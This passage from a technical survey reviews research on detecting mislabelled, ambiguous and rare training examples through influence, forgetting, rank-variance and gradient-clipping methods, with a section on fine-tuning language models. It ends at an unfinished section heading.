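George and colleagues compared random noise with the errors of imperfect labelling rules on the same 19 text and tabular datasets, training about three million models in all. Removing the flagged examples and retraining usually helped less with rule errors than with random noise. Detectors' results on the two kinds of noise were not clearly correlated, so success on random flips was a poor guide to success on rule errors. No detector was clearly the best. The most consistent one compared an example's gradient with the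 average gradient of a batch, and AUM was promising even in models that were not neural networks.

Detectors can still be useful on real errors. Li and colleagues tested SEI on chest X-rays whose labels came from written reports, taking the majority vote of five radiologists as correct. SEI had an F1 score of 83.6% and AUM 80.3%. On CIFAR-100N, where people chose the labels and about 40% are wrong, SEI scored 81.4% and AUM 74.5%. Flagging every example would have scored 57%. Part of SEI's lead comes from running on a network that had already learned to match images with text. With an ordinary ResNet-50 on the skin images with 30% confusion errors, SEI scored 65.1% and AUM 66.0%.

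### Sums of influence, and bad data with no wrong label

TracIn measures the influence of one example on another by taking the inner product of their gradients at each step that used the first example, multiplying it by the learning rate, and adding up the results. An example's influence on itself is therefore the sum of its squared gradient lengths, each multiplied by the learning rate.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared this self-influence with three signals that measure an example's influence on a clean validation set. They used three image datasets and three tabular ones, and planted several kinds of bad data:

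- randomly flipped labels, and flips from one class to another particular class
- groups of images from a different dataset, such as clothes among handwritten digits
- images with added brightness changes or stripes
- in the tabular data, a class reduced to a few examples.

Self-influence detected random flips well when they made up more than 10% of the labels. None of the four signals could detect the anomalies.

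The failure on foreign images may have happened because the clothes all got the same digit label. A network could learn "clothes mean 7" as easily as any other pattern, and no single image would then keep a large gradient for long. A summed signal measures how hard a label is to learn, and a consistent label may be easy to learn even when the inputs are strange.

One signal adds up positive and negative influences on the validation examples, so an example that strongly helps half of them and strongly harms the rest can score zero. Taking absolute values avoids this but doesn't show whether the example helps or harms. Myrtakis and colleagues also note that none of the signals uses both the sign of the influence and the class of the affected example. Their tests used 10% of each dataset and estimated influence from the last layer alone, so larger experiments might find anomalies that these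 missed.

### Choosing how many examples to flag

Turning a ranking into a list of suspects requires a cutoff, and the share of suspects that are truly mislabelled depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.985, about what CSL reached on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels flipped. Assume also that the scores of correct and wrong labels follow normal distributions with the same spread, that there are 50,000 examples, and that the detector flags as many of them as there are errors.

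| Share of wrong labels | Examples flagged | Flagged examples that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | about 320 | 65% |
| 10% | 5,000 | about 4,200 | 84% |
| 20% | 10,000 | about 8,800 | 88% |

Precision is lowest at 1% noise because correct labels outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the correct ones fills a large part of the list.

The calculation assumes a known number of errors, which is rarely available. CIFAR-10N with 9% wrong labels has 4,505 errors among 50,000 images. If 4,505 images are flagged, the best method in the benchmark table finds about 3,450 of the errors and wrongly flags about 1,050 correct labels, a precision of 77%.

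Loftus's whole-network detector estimated the share of wrong labels in this dataset to within 3 percentage points, so a team relying on such an estimate might put the share anywhere from 6% to 12%. At 6%, the team would flag 3,000 images and miss at least a third of the errors, however good the ranking. At 12%, it would flag 6,000 images, at least a quarter of them correctly labelled. Such an estimate can help set the cut-off for a score that ranks examples, but any error in it carries over to the list of flagged images.

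Another way to set the cut-off is to plant known errors. Pleiss and colleagues assigned a random part of the data to an extra, made-up class and used the scores of these examples as a reference for wrong labels. Li and colleagues did the same with SEI. With ten classes and 50,000 images, about 4,545 images get the extra label, and the detector flags any remaining image that scores below the average for those 4,545.

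The method needs no clean data, but if real errors had the same scores as the planted ones, and those scores were spread symmetrically around the average, half of the real errors would score above the cut-off and be missed. The planted labels are also assigned at random, regardless of the input, so they resemble the errors that are easy to detect. George and colleagues make a similar point, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is partly heuristic.

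When George and colleagues chose the cut-off by the loss on a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training set, flagging nothing usually gave the lowest loss, because a model that had learned the errors did well on that set. Tuning on a validation set with correct labels gave useful cut-offs, so they ask whether those labels would be better used to train the model directly.

A single cut-off can also treat classes unequally, because examples from small classes are harder to learn and get more suspicious scores. The detectors in that benchmark tended to remove more of them. Keeping the same share of every class prevents a small class from disappearing, but in the benchmark it sometimes improved the final model, sometimes made it worse, and often made little difference.

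## Whether flagged examples harm generalisation

Knowing that an example is mislabelled, ambiguous or rare is not enough to decide whether to remove it. An example harms generalisation if networks trained without it are, on average, more accurate on new data than networks trained with it. By this test, some of the examples that training signals flag most strongly are useful.

### Training with and without an example

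Feldman and Zhang measure the influence of training example i on a test example with input x and label y as

infl(i, x) = Pr[h(x) = y, h trained on S] − Pr[h(x) = y, h trained on S without i]

The memorisation score of example i is its influence on itself. The example's average influence over all new data is its effect on accuracy, and the example is harmful if that average is negative. An example can have a high memorisation score and almost no influence on anything else, so memorisation alone is not a sign of harm.

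The effect of a single example on average test accuracy is too small to measure directly. Suppose that leaving out one CIFAR-100 image raises the chance of classifying one test image correctly by 20 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, overall accuracy rises by 0.002 points. Accuracy varied by about 0.28 points between runs in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, so it would take about 40,000 runs with the image and 40,000 without it to reduce the uncertainty to the size of the effect. Experimenters therefore remove examples in groups, or estimate the influence without retraining.

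Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, took the second route. They trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then used gradients and an approximate Hessian to estimate each training image's average effect on the loss of the misclassified test images. One cut-off on this estimate flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled images and 0.40% of the others, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

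The set-up favoured the method because Jørgensen and colleagues chose a network whose accuracy clearly suffered from the flipped labels, and they had test images with reliable labels. A correctly labelled image can also harm a particular prediction. In one of their examples, the network misclassified a 4 as a 2, and several correctly labelled 2s in the training set had raised the loss on that 4.

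### Memorised examples that help

Feldman's long-tail theory explains why memorising can improve accuracy. It treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as blue peacocks and white ones. A few are common, but many are so rare that the training set contains at most one example of each.

Suppose 5,000 subpopulations each make up one in 50,000 of the data, and the training set has 50,000 examples. Each subpopulation has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 1,840 of them do. New examples from those subpopulations make up 3.7% of all new data, and a network can get them right only if it memorises its one training example of each. Some other examples that appear once are label errors or oddities that will never recur, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the useful ones. A network that memorises none of these examples loses up to 3.7 points of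 accuracy, while one that memorises them all loses much less, because an isolated wrong label affects few new inputs.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing memorised examples. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6.

They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of those test images, 774 were each influenced by a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, had the following effect over 100 runs.

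| Test images | Full training set | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The drop on the 888 images accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images had helped almost entirely by improving predictions on a few similar test images, as the theory predicts.

The benefit is partly an artefact of how people collected the data. Influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the influences were smaller and mostly linked images that only looked alike. The search also considered only positive influences, so it could not find harmful examples. The results show that memorised examples are useful as a group, and that deleting every example with a high memorisation score would remove useful examples along with the errors.

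### Why the gradient norm cannot separate rare from mislabelled

If a network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.05 and another class 0.9, the error vector is the same whether the label is wrong or the image is an unusual member of the labelled class. If the input vectors to the last layer also have equal length, that layer's gradient norm is the same too.

The two cases differ in their effect on other examples. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 1) and a loss of half the squared error. Typical inputs are (1, 0) with the label +1, which the model predicts exactly. One typical input is wrongly labelled −1, and a rare input, (0, 1), is correctly labelled −1. The model predicts 1 for both, so both errors are 2. The table shows the result of one step on each example at a learning rate of 0.1.

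| Example | Gradient | Gradient norm | New weights | Loss on typical inputs | Loss on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled typical input | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.8, 1) | 0 → 0.02 | 2 → 2 |
| Correctly labelled rare input | (0, 2) | 2 | (1, 0.8) | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1.62 |

A mislabelled example and a rare but correctly labelled one can produce equally large gradients. Training on the mislabelled example makes the model worse on common inputs, while training on the rare one improves it on other rare inputs without affecting common ones. The direction of the gradient is therefore more informative than its length. One way to use this difference is to train on more data of the same kind and check which labels the new data contradict.

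### Second-split forgetting

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) randomly split a dataset into two halves. They train a network on the first half until it classifies every example there correctly, then continue training on the second half alone. The second-split forgetting time of a first-half example is the epoch in this second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

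The model should quickly forget a mislabelled truck, because the second half contains many correctly labelled trucks that push its prediction back towards "truck". It should forget a rare example more slowly, because little in the second half resembles it. It should remember examples from a complex but common group, because the second half contains more examples of the same pattern.

The researchers proved a version of this for a linear model with many more weights than examples. They assume that the groups' average inputs are at right angles to one another and that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples. After a suitable amount of training on the second half, the model has forgotten the mislabelled example but not the rare one. This separation is temporary, because if training continues indefinitely, the weights approach a solution that depends only on the second half,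 and the model forgets the rare example too.

One test of whether forgetting time reflects rarity used a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subgroups, with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Subgroup size strongly affected when the network learned an image in the first stage, but hardly affected when it forgot the image. Another test mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

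The gain in plain error detection was smaller. The next table gives AUROCs with 10% of the labels flipped at random. The combined score uses both learning time and forgetting time.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs classified correctly | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Summed probability of the label | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
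| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time alone beat every first-stage score only on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Signals summed over one ordinary training run did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Combining the two times gave the best result on all three datasets, which suggests that they carry different information.

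When Maini, Garg and colleagues removed the images that a network had learned last and retrained it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than when they removed images at random. Removing the images that the network forgot first improved accuracy when some labels were wrong, and when no labels had been flipped, it still reduced accuracy less than random removal did. On CIFAR-10-like images produced by a generative model, removing the first-forgotten ones raised accuracy on real images by up to 10 points, but the second half of the training data in that test consisted of real, cleanly labelled images, which amounts to having trusted data.

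The method also found natural errors. One of the first film-review sentences that a language model forgot was "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive. But examples forgotten early are not always mislabelled. When a network was trained to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included correctly labelled horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. The network had learned from the second half of the data to associate blue backgrounds with planes. A rare example that resembles a common group from another class can therefore look just like a label error. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the groups are at right angles.

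Forgetting times from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Across architectures, the correlation was 0.63. If the learning rate in the second stage is very low, the network can learn the second half without forgetting anything, and if it is very high, training may fail and the network may forget everything.

### When pruning keeps the wrong labels

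Data pruning often keeps the highest-scoring examples, on the grounds that they are the most informative. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, prove that this backfires when the score is also good at detecting label errors.

Let A be the score's AUROC for detecting wrong labels and let α be the share of the data to keep. Their theorem gives two thresholds:

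- If A ≥ 1 − α(1 − α), the kept subset has at least as large a share of wrong labels as the full dataset, which is also what a random subset has on average.
- If A ≤ α(1 − α), its share of wrong labels is at most that of the full dataset.

The thresholds are 0.8125 and 0.1875 for keeping a quarter of the data, and 0.75 and 0.25 for keeping half. They do not depend on how many labels are wrong.

The proof counts pairs of one wrong and one correct label. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. A random quarter of the labels contains about 25 wrong and 225 correct ones. If the highest-scoring quarter has the same mixture, each of its 225 correct labels scores higher than each of the 75 wrong labels outside it. The correct label therefore scores higher in at least 225 × 75 = 16,875 pairs, or 18.75%, so the AUROC is at most 0.8125. If that quarter had fewer wrong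 labels, the correct label would score higher in more pairs, and the maximum AUROC would be lower.

Even moderately good detectors pass the upper threshold. The summed loss reaches an AUROC of about 0.985 on randomly flipped labels. At that AUROC, the theorem's more detailed bound implies that if 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, at least 37% of the labels in its top-scoring quarter are wrong, and the maximum possible is 40%.

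Horváth and colleagues flipped 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, then trained a VGG-19 image network on the quarter of the images with the highest EL2N scores (the average length of the prediction error). It reached 27.5% test accuracy, against 81.8% for a network trained on a random quarter for the same number of steps. At most 40% of the highest-scoring quarter could have been mislabelled, so the difficulty of the correctly labelled images probably contributed too. Even with clean labels, training on the highest-scoring quarter gave accuracy about 4 points lower than training on a random quarter.

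The opposite rule, keeping the lowest-scoring examples, gives clean subsets, but they contain mostly easy examples. A useful score should therefore be low for examples that are nearly always hard or nearly always easy, and high for those in between.

### Disagreement between networks

Horváth and colleagues build two such scores from three small, independently initialised networks. Each trains on the noisy data for 20 epochs, early enough that it has not memorised many wrong labels. They then rank all the examples by loss in each network and divide by the number of examples, so that the hardest example has rank 1 and the easiest is close to 0. If rₖ is an example's rank in network k and r̄ is its average rank, the scores are

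DR-IS = average of (rₖ − r̄)², TRV = r̄(1 − r̄)

DR-IS (disagreement-regularised importance sampling) measures how much the networks disagree about an example's difficulty. TRV (total rank variance) is called "total" because it equals DR-IS plus the average of rₖ(1 − rₖ) over the networks. It is highest for examples of intermediate average difficulty.

| Example | Ranks in three networks | DR-IS | TRV |
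|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Borderline | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| Hard for all three | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Mislabelled, but one network finds it easier | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.14 |

Keeping the top quarter in the main experiment gave a cut-off of about 0.02 for DR-IS and 0.24 for TRV. The mislabelled example in the last row would pass the DR-IS cut-off but not the TRV one, so TRV is better for pruning in this setting. The third row applies to a typical mislabelled example, but a rare, correctly labelled example that is hard for all three networks would get the same scores. Neither score reliably distinguishes rare examples from mislabelled ones, and pruning by either would probably discard some of the examples that Feldman and Zhang found useful.

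Using ranks is essential because the variance of raw losses can be high for mislabelled examples. Suppose three networks give a wrong label probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and give a borderline example's label 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The wrong label's losses are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, with a variance of 3.5, while the borderline example's are 1.6, 0.2 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.33. A score based on raw loss variance would therefore select the mislabelled example over the borderline one. The fluctuating loss of mislabelled examples within a run can mislead in the same way. Once losses are converted to ranks, all three of the wrong label's losses are near the top, so their variance is almost zero. Subsets chosen by the variance of raw or standardised losses were 53–55% mislabelled, compared with 7–9% with ranks.

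### What the rank scores gain and cost

The next table gives test accuracy in percent after training on a quarter of CIFAR-10. For the targeted noise, Horváth and colleagues flipped the labels of the 25% of images with the highest gradient norms in a separate network trained on clean labels. AUM is the average margin, and here it keeps the images whose labels the networks support most strongly.

| Score used to keep a quarter | Clean labels | 10% random flips | 25% targeted flips | Share of wrong labels kept, targeted flips |
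|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 87.8 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 25% |
| EL2N | 83.6 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 87% |
| AUM | 80.6 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 0.1% |
| DR-IS | 87.3 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 7% |
| TRV | 86.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 4% |

TRV beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 points in every noisy setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under targeted noise, AUM selected an almost perfectly clean subset but still did 6 points worse than TRV, because the images it kept were mostly easy. Removing every wrong label is therefore not enough if useful hard examples are removed too.

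On clean CIFAR-10, TRV scored 1.4 points lower than random selection and DR-IS about 0.4 points lower. On clean CIFAR-100, both did better than random selection. The three small networks add only 2 to 4% to the computation of the main training run.

The scores can also set how often training visits each example instead of deciding what to remove. This is importance sampling, which gives rarely visited examples a larger weight when they do appear, so that the average step stays the same. If x is the average score of the mislabelled examples divided by the average score of all examples, Horváth and colleagues show that mislabelled examples receive

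(x + ξ) / (1 + ξ)

times as many visits as under uniform sampling, where ξ sets how much uniform sampling to mix in. With ξ = 0.1 and 25% targeted noise, DR-IS had x = 0.44, so training visited mislabelled examples about half as often as usual. Gradient-norm sampling had x = 3.6 and sent 83% of its visits to them, and the network did no better than guessing.

Training on wrong labels more often does not always harm accuracy. With 10% of labels randomly flipped, gradient-norm sampling chose mislabelled examples 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling did, but reached 89.3% accuracy compared with 87.8% for uniform sampling. The theorem covers only how often the network trains on wrong labels, so it does not predict the final accuracy.

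DR-IS sampling reached 90.4% in the same test, and 87.0% against 77.7% when 25% of the labels were randomly flipped. Stopping ordinary training early gives much of that gain. DR-IS scored only 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than uniform sampling stopped at its best epoch, which the researchers chose using the test set. On clean data, DR-IS scored 1.2 points lower.

The average step is the same as in ordinary training, so it doesn't explain the improvement. Horváth and colleagues suggest that memorising a wrong label takes repeated exposure. An example with zero DR-IS appears about 11 times less often, with a weight about 11 times larger, and the correct examples may undo each large update before the next one. The networks did fit only 8 to 17% of the wrong labels, instead of 56 to 97%, but the explanation remains a hypothesis. The large weights can also make training unstable unless the learning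 rate starts low.

Results on human labels were more mixed. In CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, keeping a quarter of the data by AUM gave 76.9% accuracy, against 71.4% for DR-IS and 66.8% for TRV. Horváth and colleagues also kept half the data in Food-101, a set of food photographs whose labels are more often ambiguous than plainly wrong. DR-IS reached 82.9%, about the same as random selection at 82.7%, while TRV scored 1.3 points below random, AUM 4.9 and EL2N 8.4. Without clearly wrong labels to avoid, the rank scores offered no real benefit, but they did less harm than AUM and EL2N.

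A team can check in advance which situation it faces. Horváth and colleagues treat an example as a suspected error if all three small networks give its label a probability below one half. With 25% targeted noise, this rule gave an estimated error rate of 23%, and 88% of the suspected errors were truly mislabelled. The researchers then use the suspected errors in place of the real ones to estimate a score's AUROC. The check works only if training stops before the small networks memorise the labels, and the researchers give no rule for choosing that point on a new dataset.

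### Limiting how hard an example can push

Gradient clipping does not protect against label noise in general, even in a linear classifier, as Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ and keeps its direction. If bad examples do harm because their gradients are too large, clipping should help without anyone having to identify those examples.

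With one example per step, clipping the part of the gradient that comes from the loss amounts to replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line. The modified loss still grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in rejecting a wrong label. Menon and colleagues show that, for any clipping threshold, there are data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly when the labels are clean, but on which the best classifier under the modified loss does no better than guessing once some labels are flipped at random.

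Their construction, which adapts earlier work by Long and Servedio, uses points like these, all with the correct label +1:

- (1, 0)
- (0.04, 0.2)
- (0.04, −0.04), twice.

A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets every point right. But when random flips give some copies of (1, 0) the label −1, a large w₁ increases the loss on those copies, so w₁ stays small. The point (0.04, 0.2) then pulls w₂ up five times as strongly as each copy of (0.04, −0.04) pulls it down. Once w₂ exceeds w₁, the classifier gets both copies of (0.04, −0.04) wrong, which is half of the data. The gradients on these points are small, so clipping them does not solve the problem.

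People usually clip the average gradient of a batch, which cannot change the balance between good and bad examples. Suppose nine correct examples each push a weight by +0.1 and a mislabelled one pushes it by −2. The total is −1.1, so the average is also negative, and clipping it doesn't change its sign. Clipping each example's push to a size of at most 0.1 before adding them gives 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, which has the right sign.

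Menon and colleagues tested batch clipping on image networks with τ = 0.1. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiments with a slightly different network. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data and share of labels flipped | Original, no clipping | Original, clipping | Replication, no clipping | Replication, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
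| CIFAR-10, 0% | 92.4 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 66.6 | 28.8 | 75.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 11.4 | 9.0 | 26.7 | 12.9 |

Clipping helped on very noisy CIFAR-10, and it helped much more in the replication than in the original study. It hurt on CIFAR-100 at every noise level. Both studies used the same clipping threshold throughout, so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest tuning it for each case to make the comparison fairer.

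Menon and colleagues also propose a cap that does have a guarantee against random flips. The slope of the cross-entropy loss −log p has size 1/p, which is large when the label's probability p is small, and they limit it to τ. When p is below 1/τ, the push on the labelled class's raw score is then τp(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. With p = 0.01 and τ = 2, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.02, so a label that the network considers very unlikely has almost no effect on training. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the cap raised accuracy from 40.6% to 72.2%, and the replication found a similar gain.

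The same cap makes the network ignore correct labels it has not yet learned. In the replication, with τ = 10, accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 fell from 75.4% to 60.6%. One likely reason is that an untrained network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, where the cap reduces the gradient to a tenth of its usual size. Raising τ to 50 removed the drop in accuracy on clean data but also left almost no gain at 60% noise.

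In line with the negative result, most later methods limit something other than the weight gradient. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) also clips the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the norm of the vector of raw class scores. In experiments, this made cross-entropy training more robust to wrong labels and worked better than capping each score separately, especially when the label errors depended on the image.

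Clipping each example separately has had some success in an unusual kind of training. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, fine-tuned language models without computing gradients. Their method shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and uses the difference in each example's loss to decide how far to move. If c is the cap on that difference, they prove that clipping multiplies an example's average push by

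2Φ(c/‖g‖) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖g‖ is the length of the example's gradient. An example whose gradient has length c keeps 68% of its push, and one with a gradient ten times as long keeps 8%. Their pushes therefore end up nearly the same size, at 0.68c and 0.80c.

In tests with deliberately wrong labels, clipping each example made the models' predictions more robust. On the original labels of the SNLI sentence pairs, it raised accuracy from 80.9% to about 83%, whereas clipping the whole batch gave at most 81.1%. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the gain to giving less weight to examples that are hard to fit. They got similar results without clipping by retraining on only the examples with the smallest losses. They saw the effect only in gradient-free training, so it does not overturn the result of Menon and colleagues for ordinary training.

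## Learnability signals in language-model fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most tests of training signals use image classifiers trained from random weights, over many passes through the data, with one label per image. Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller dataset, differs in all three respects. Reinforcement learning differs even more, because the model gets a reward for its own answers instead of a target to copy. Studies in these settings mostly record losses and success rates, and few record gradients or weight movement.

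### What changes when the model is pretrained

Fine-tuning usually lasts a few epochs, so the model may never memorise a wrong target, and its loss on that example can still be high at the end. This makes the final loss more informative than in a classifier that has fitted every example. The loss before the first step is also informative, because a pretrained model already predicts some examples much better than others, whereas an untrained classifier has almost the same loss on every image.

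The weights also move little compared with their size, so the weight norm hardly changes. Many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 4, training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, which leaves the model much less capacity to memorise. Because B starts at zero, the norm of the added product measures how far the weights have moved from their pretrained values.

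Text rarely has a single right target. If a model gives each word in a sensible ten-word answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a thousand, because the model also assigns probability to other wordings. A high loss may therefore come from unusual phrasing rather than an error.

### Disputed labels in low-rank fine-tuning

*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) compares each example's loss with how much people disagree about its label. It uses the ChaosNLI dataset, which has 100 human labels for each sentence pair, stating whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Steele measures disagreement by the entropy of these labels, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1.10 if the three labels tie. A 95–4–1 split has an entropy of 0.22 and counts as clean, while a 60–30–10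 split has an entropy of 0.90 and counts as contested.

Steele fine-tuned six models with 66 million to 3 billion weights on these pairs and 20,000 ordinary ones, using the majority vote as the label. In all six, the average loss on contested pairs rose during LoRA training. In RoBERTa-base with a rank of 4, it rose by about 0.17, while the loss on clean pairs fell by 0.59. With full fine-tuning, which Steele ran on the four smaller models, both losses fell.

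The experiments covered 25 combinations of model, training method and dataset. In all of them, pairs with more disagreement tended to have a higher average loss over training. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, and 21 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in loss.

Growing confidence might explain the rising loss. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, and the label it rates most likely is the majority label 60% of the time, its average loss is 1.26. Giving each label a probability of one third would reduce the loss to 1.10. Steele doubts this explanation because full fine-tuning produced even more confident predictions without the rise. But full fine-tuning can memorise the majority label of each contested pair, and confidence then lowers the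 loss. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out confidence as the cause under LoRA.

Unreliable majority votes are a less likely cause, since the loss rose just as much when Steele trained on the full distribution of the 100 labels. Replacing the labels of 60% of the clean pairs with random ones raised their average loss only from 0.719 to 0.728. A rising loss under LoRA therefore seems to be a better sign of ambiguity than of mislabelling.

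Steele mainly measured losses and did not track weight movement, but did record gradients in one run of one model. Gradients for contested pairs were about 3.9 times as long as those for clean pairs, yet the combined gradients of the two groups pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8 under LoRA. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly opposite gradients for wrong and correct image labels.

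### Wrong targets and messy inputs

Noise in the target does much more damage than noise in the input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, after corrupting 20 to 40% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy for sentiment classification and F1 for question answering.

| Task and model | Clean data | 40% wrong targets | 40% with typing errors |
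|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |

A review's sentiment label is still predictable from the text if a few words are misspelt, but not if the label is flipped. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions with 30% wrong targets but 73.9 with 40%, so some of the differences in scores are probably chance. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, also found that removing or shuffling words in the training instructions sometimes improved performance, so a detector that flags every odd input may discard harmless or even useful data.

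The 2026 analysis measures task scores, internal representations and attention patterns, but not gradients, weight movement or the learning of individual examples. Wrong targets mainly distorted the layers that held the most information about the task, while the order in which the models attended to words barely changed.

### Gradients from short runs and single examples

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, use gradients to forecast how a whole fine-tuning run will turn out. They first train for only 100 steps, a probe run, and record the length of the batch gradient at each step. With T = 100 steps and gradient gₜ at step t, two of their features are

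mean: μ = (1/T) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖

variance: σ² = (1/T) Σₜ (‖gₜ‖ − μ)²

Luo and colleagues expect a high variance in gradient length to indicate unstable training. For example, the lengths 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, 1.8, 0.2, 1.8 both have a mean of 1, but their variances are 0 and 0.64. Luo and colleagues also measure losses and record how far the weights have moved from initialisation at the end of the probe.

The predictor combines ten features of the probe with 14 of the dataset, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates. Luo and colleagues trained it on part of a collection of more than 1,300 LoRA runs, some of which used datasets with up to 20% label noise. On 370 held-out runs, its typical error in predicting the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 1.47 percentage points.

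Gradients and weight movement may have contributed little to this accuracy. The ten probe features alone gave an error of 3.38 points, no better than the 3.33 from just the slope of the probe's loss curve. The most important features were the stability of the loss, its flatness around the current weights, and the shares of outliers and near-duplicates in the data.

The forecast applies to a whole run rather than to individual examples, and poor settings can be mistaken for poor data. In one failing run, Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers. The score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%, but because they made these changes together, the result doesn't show whether the data or the settings caused the failure.

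Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, score individual examples by the direction of their gradients. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares each fine-tuning example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe responses, using only the last four blocks of the model to save computation. They first tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, where the score's AUROC reached 0.865. Removing the 20% of examples in a general fine-tuning dataset that aligned most with unsafe responses then cut the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%, while largely preserving their abilities. The method needs a collection of unsafe responses, much as influence methods need trusted test examples.

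### Rewards instead of labels

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The standard algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), converts the reward of each attempt into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

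Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the problem produces no update.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, and so produces an update, with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, this probability is 34% at p = 0.05 and over 99% at p = 0.5. Hard problems update the weights less often, but each update can be large.

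### Six reward trajectories

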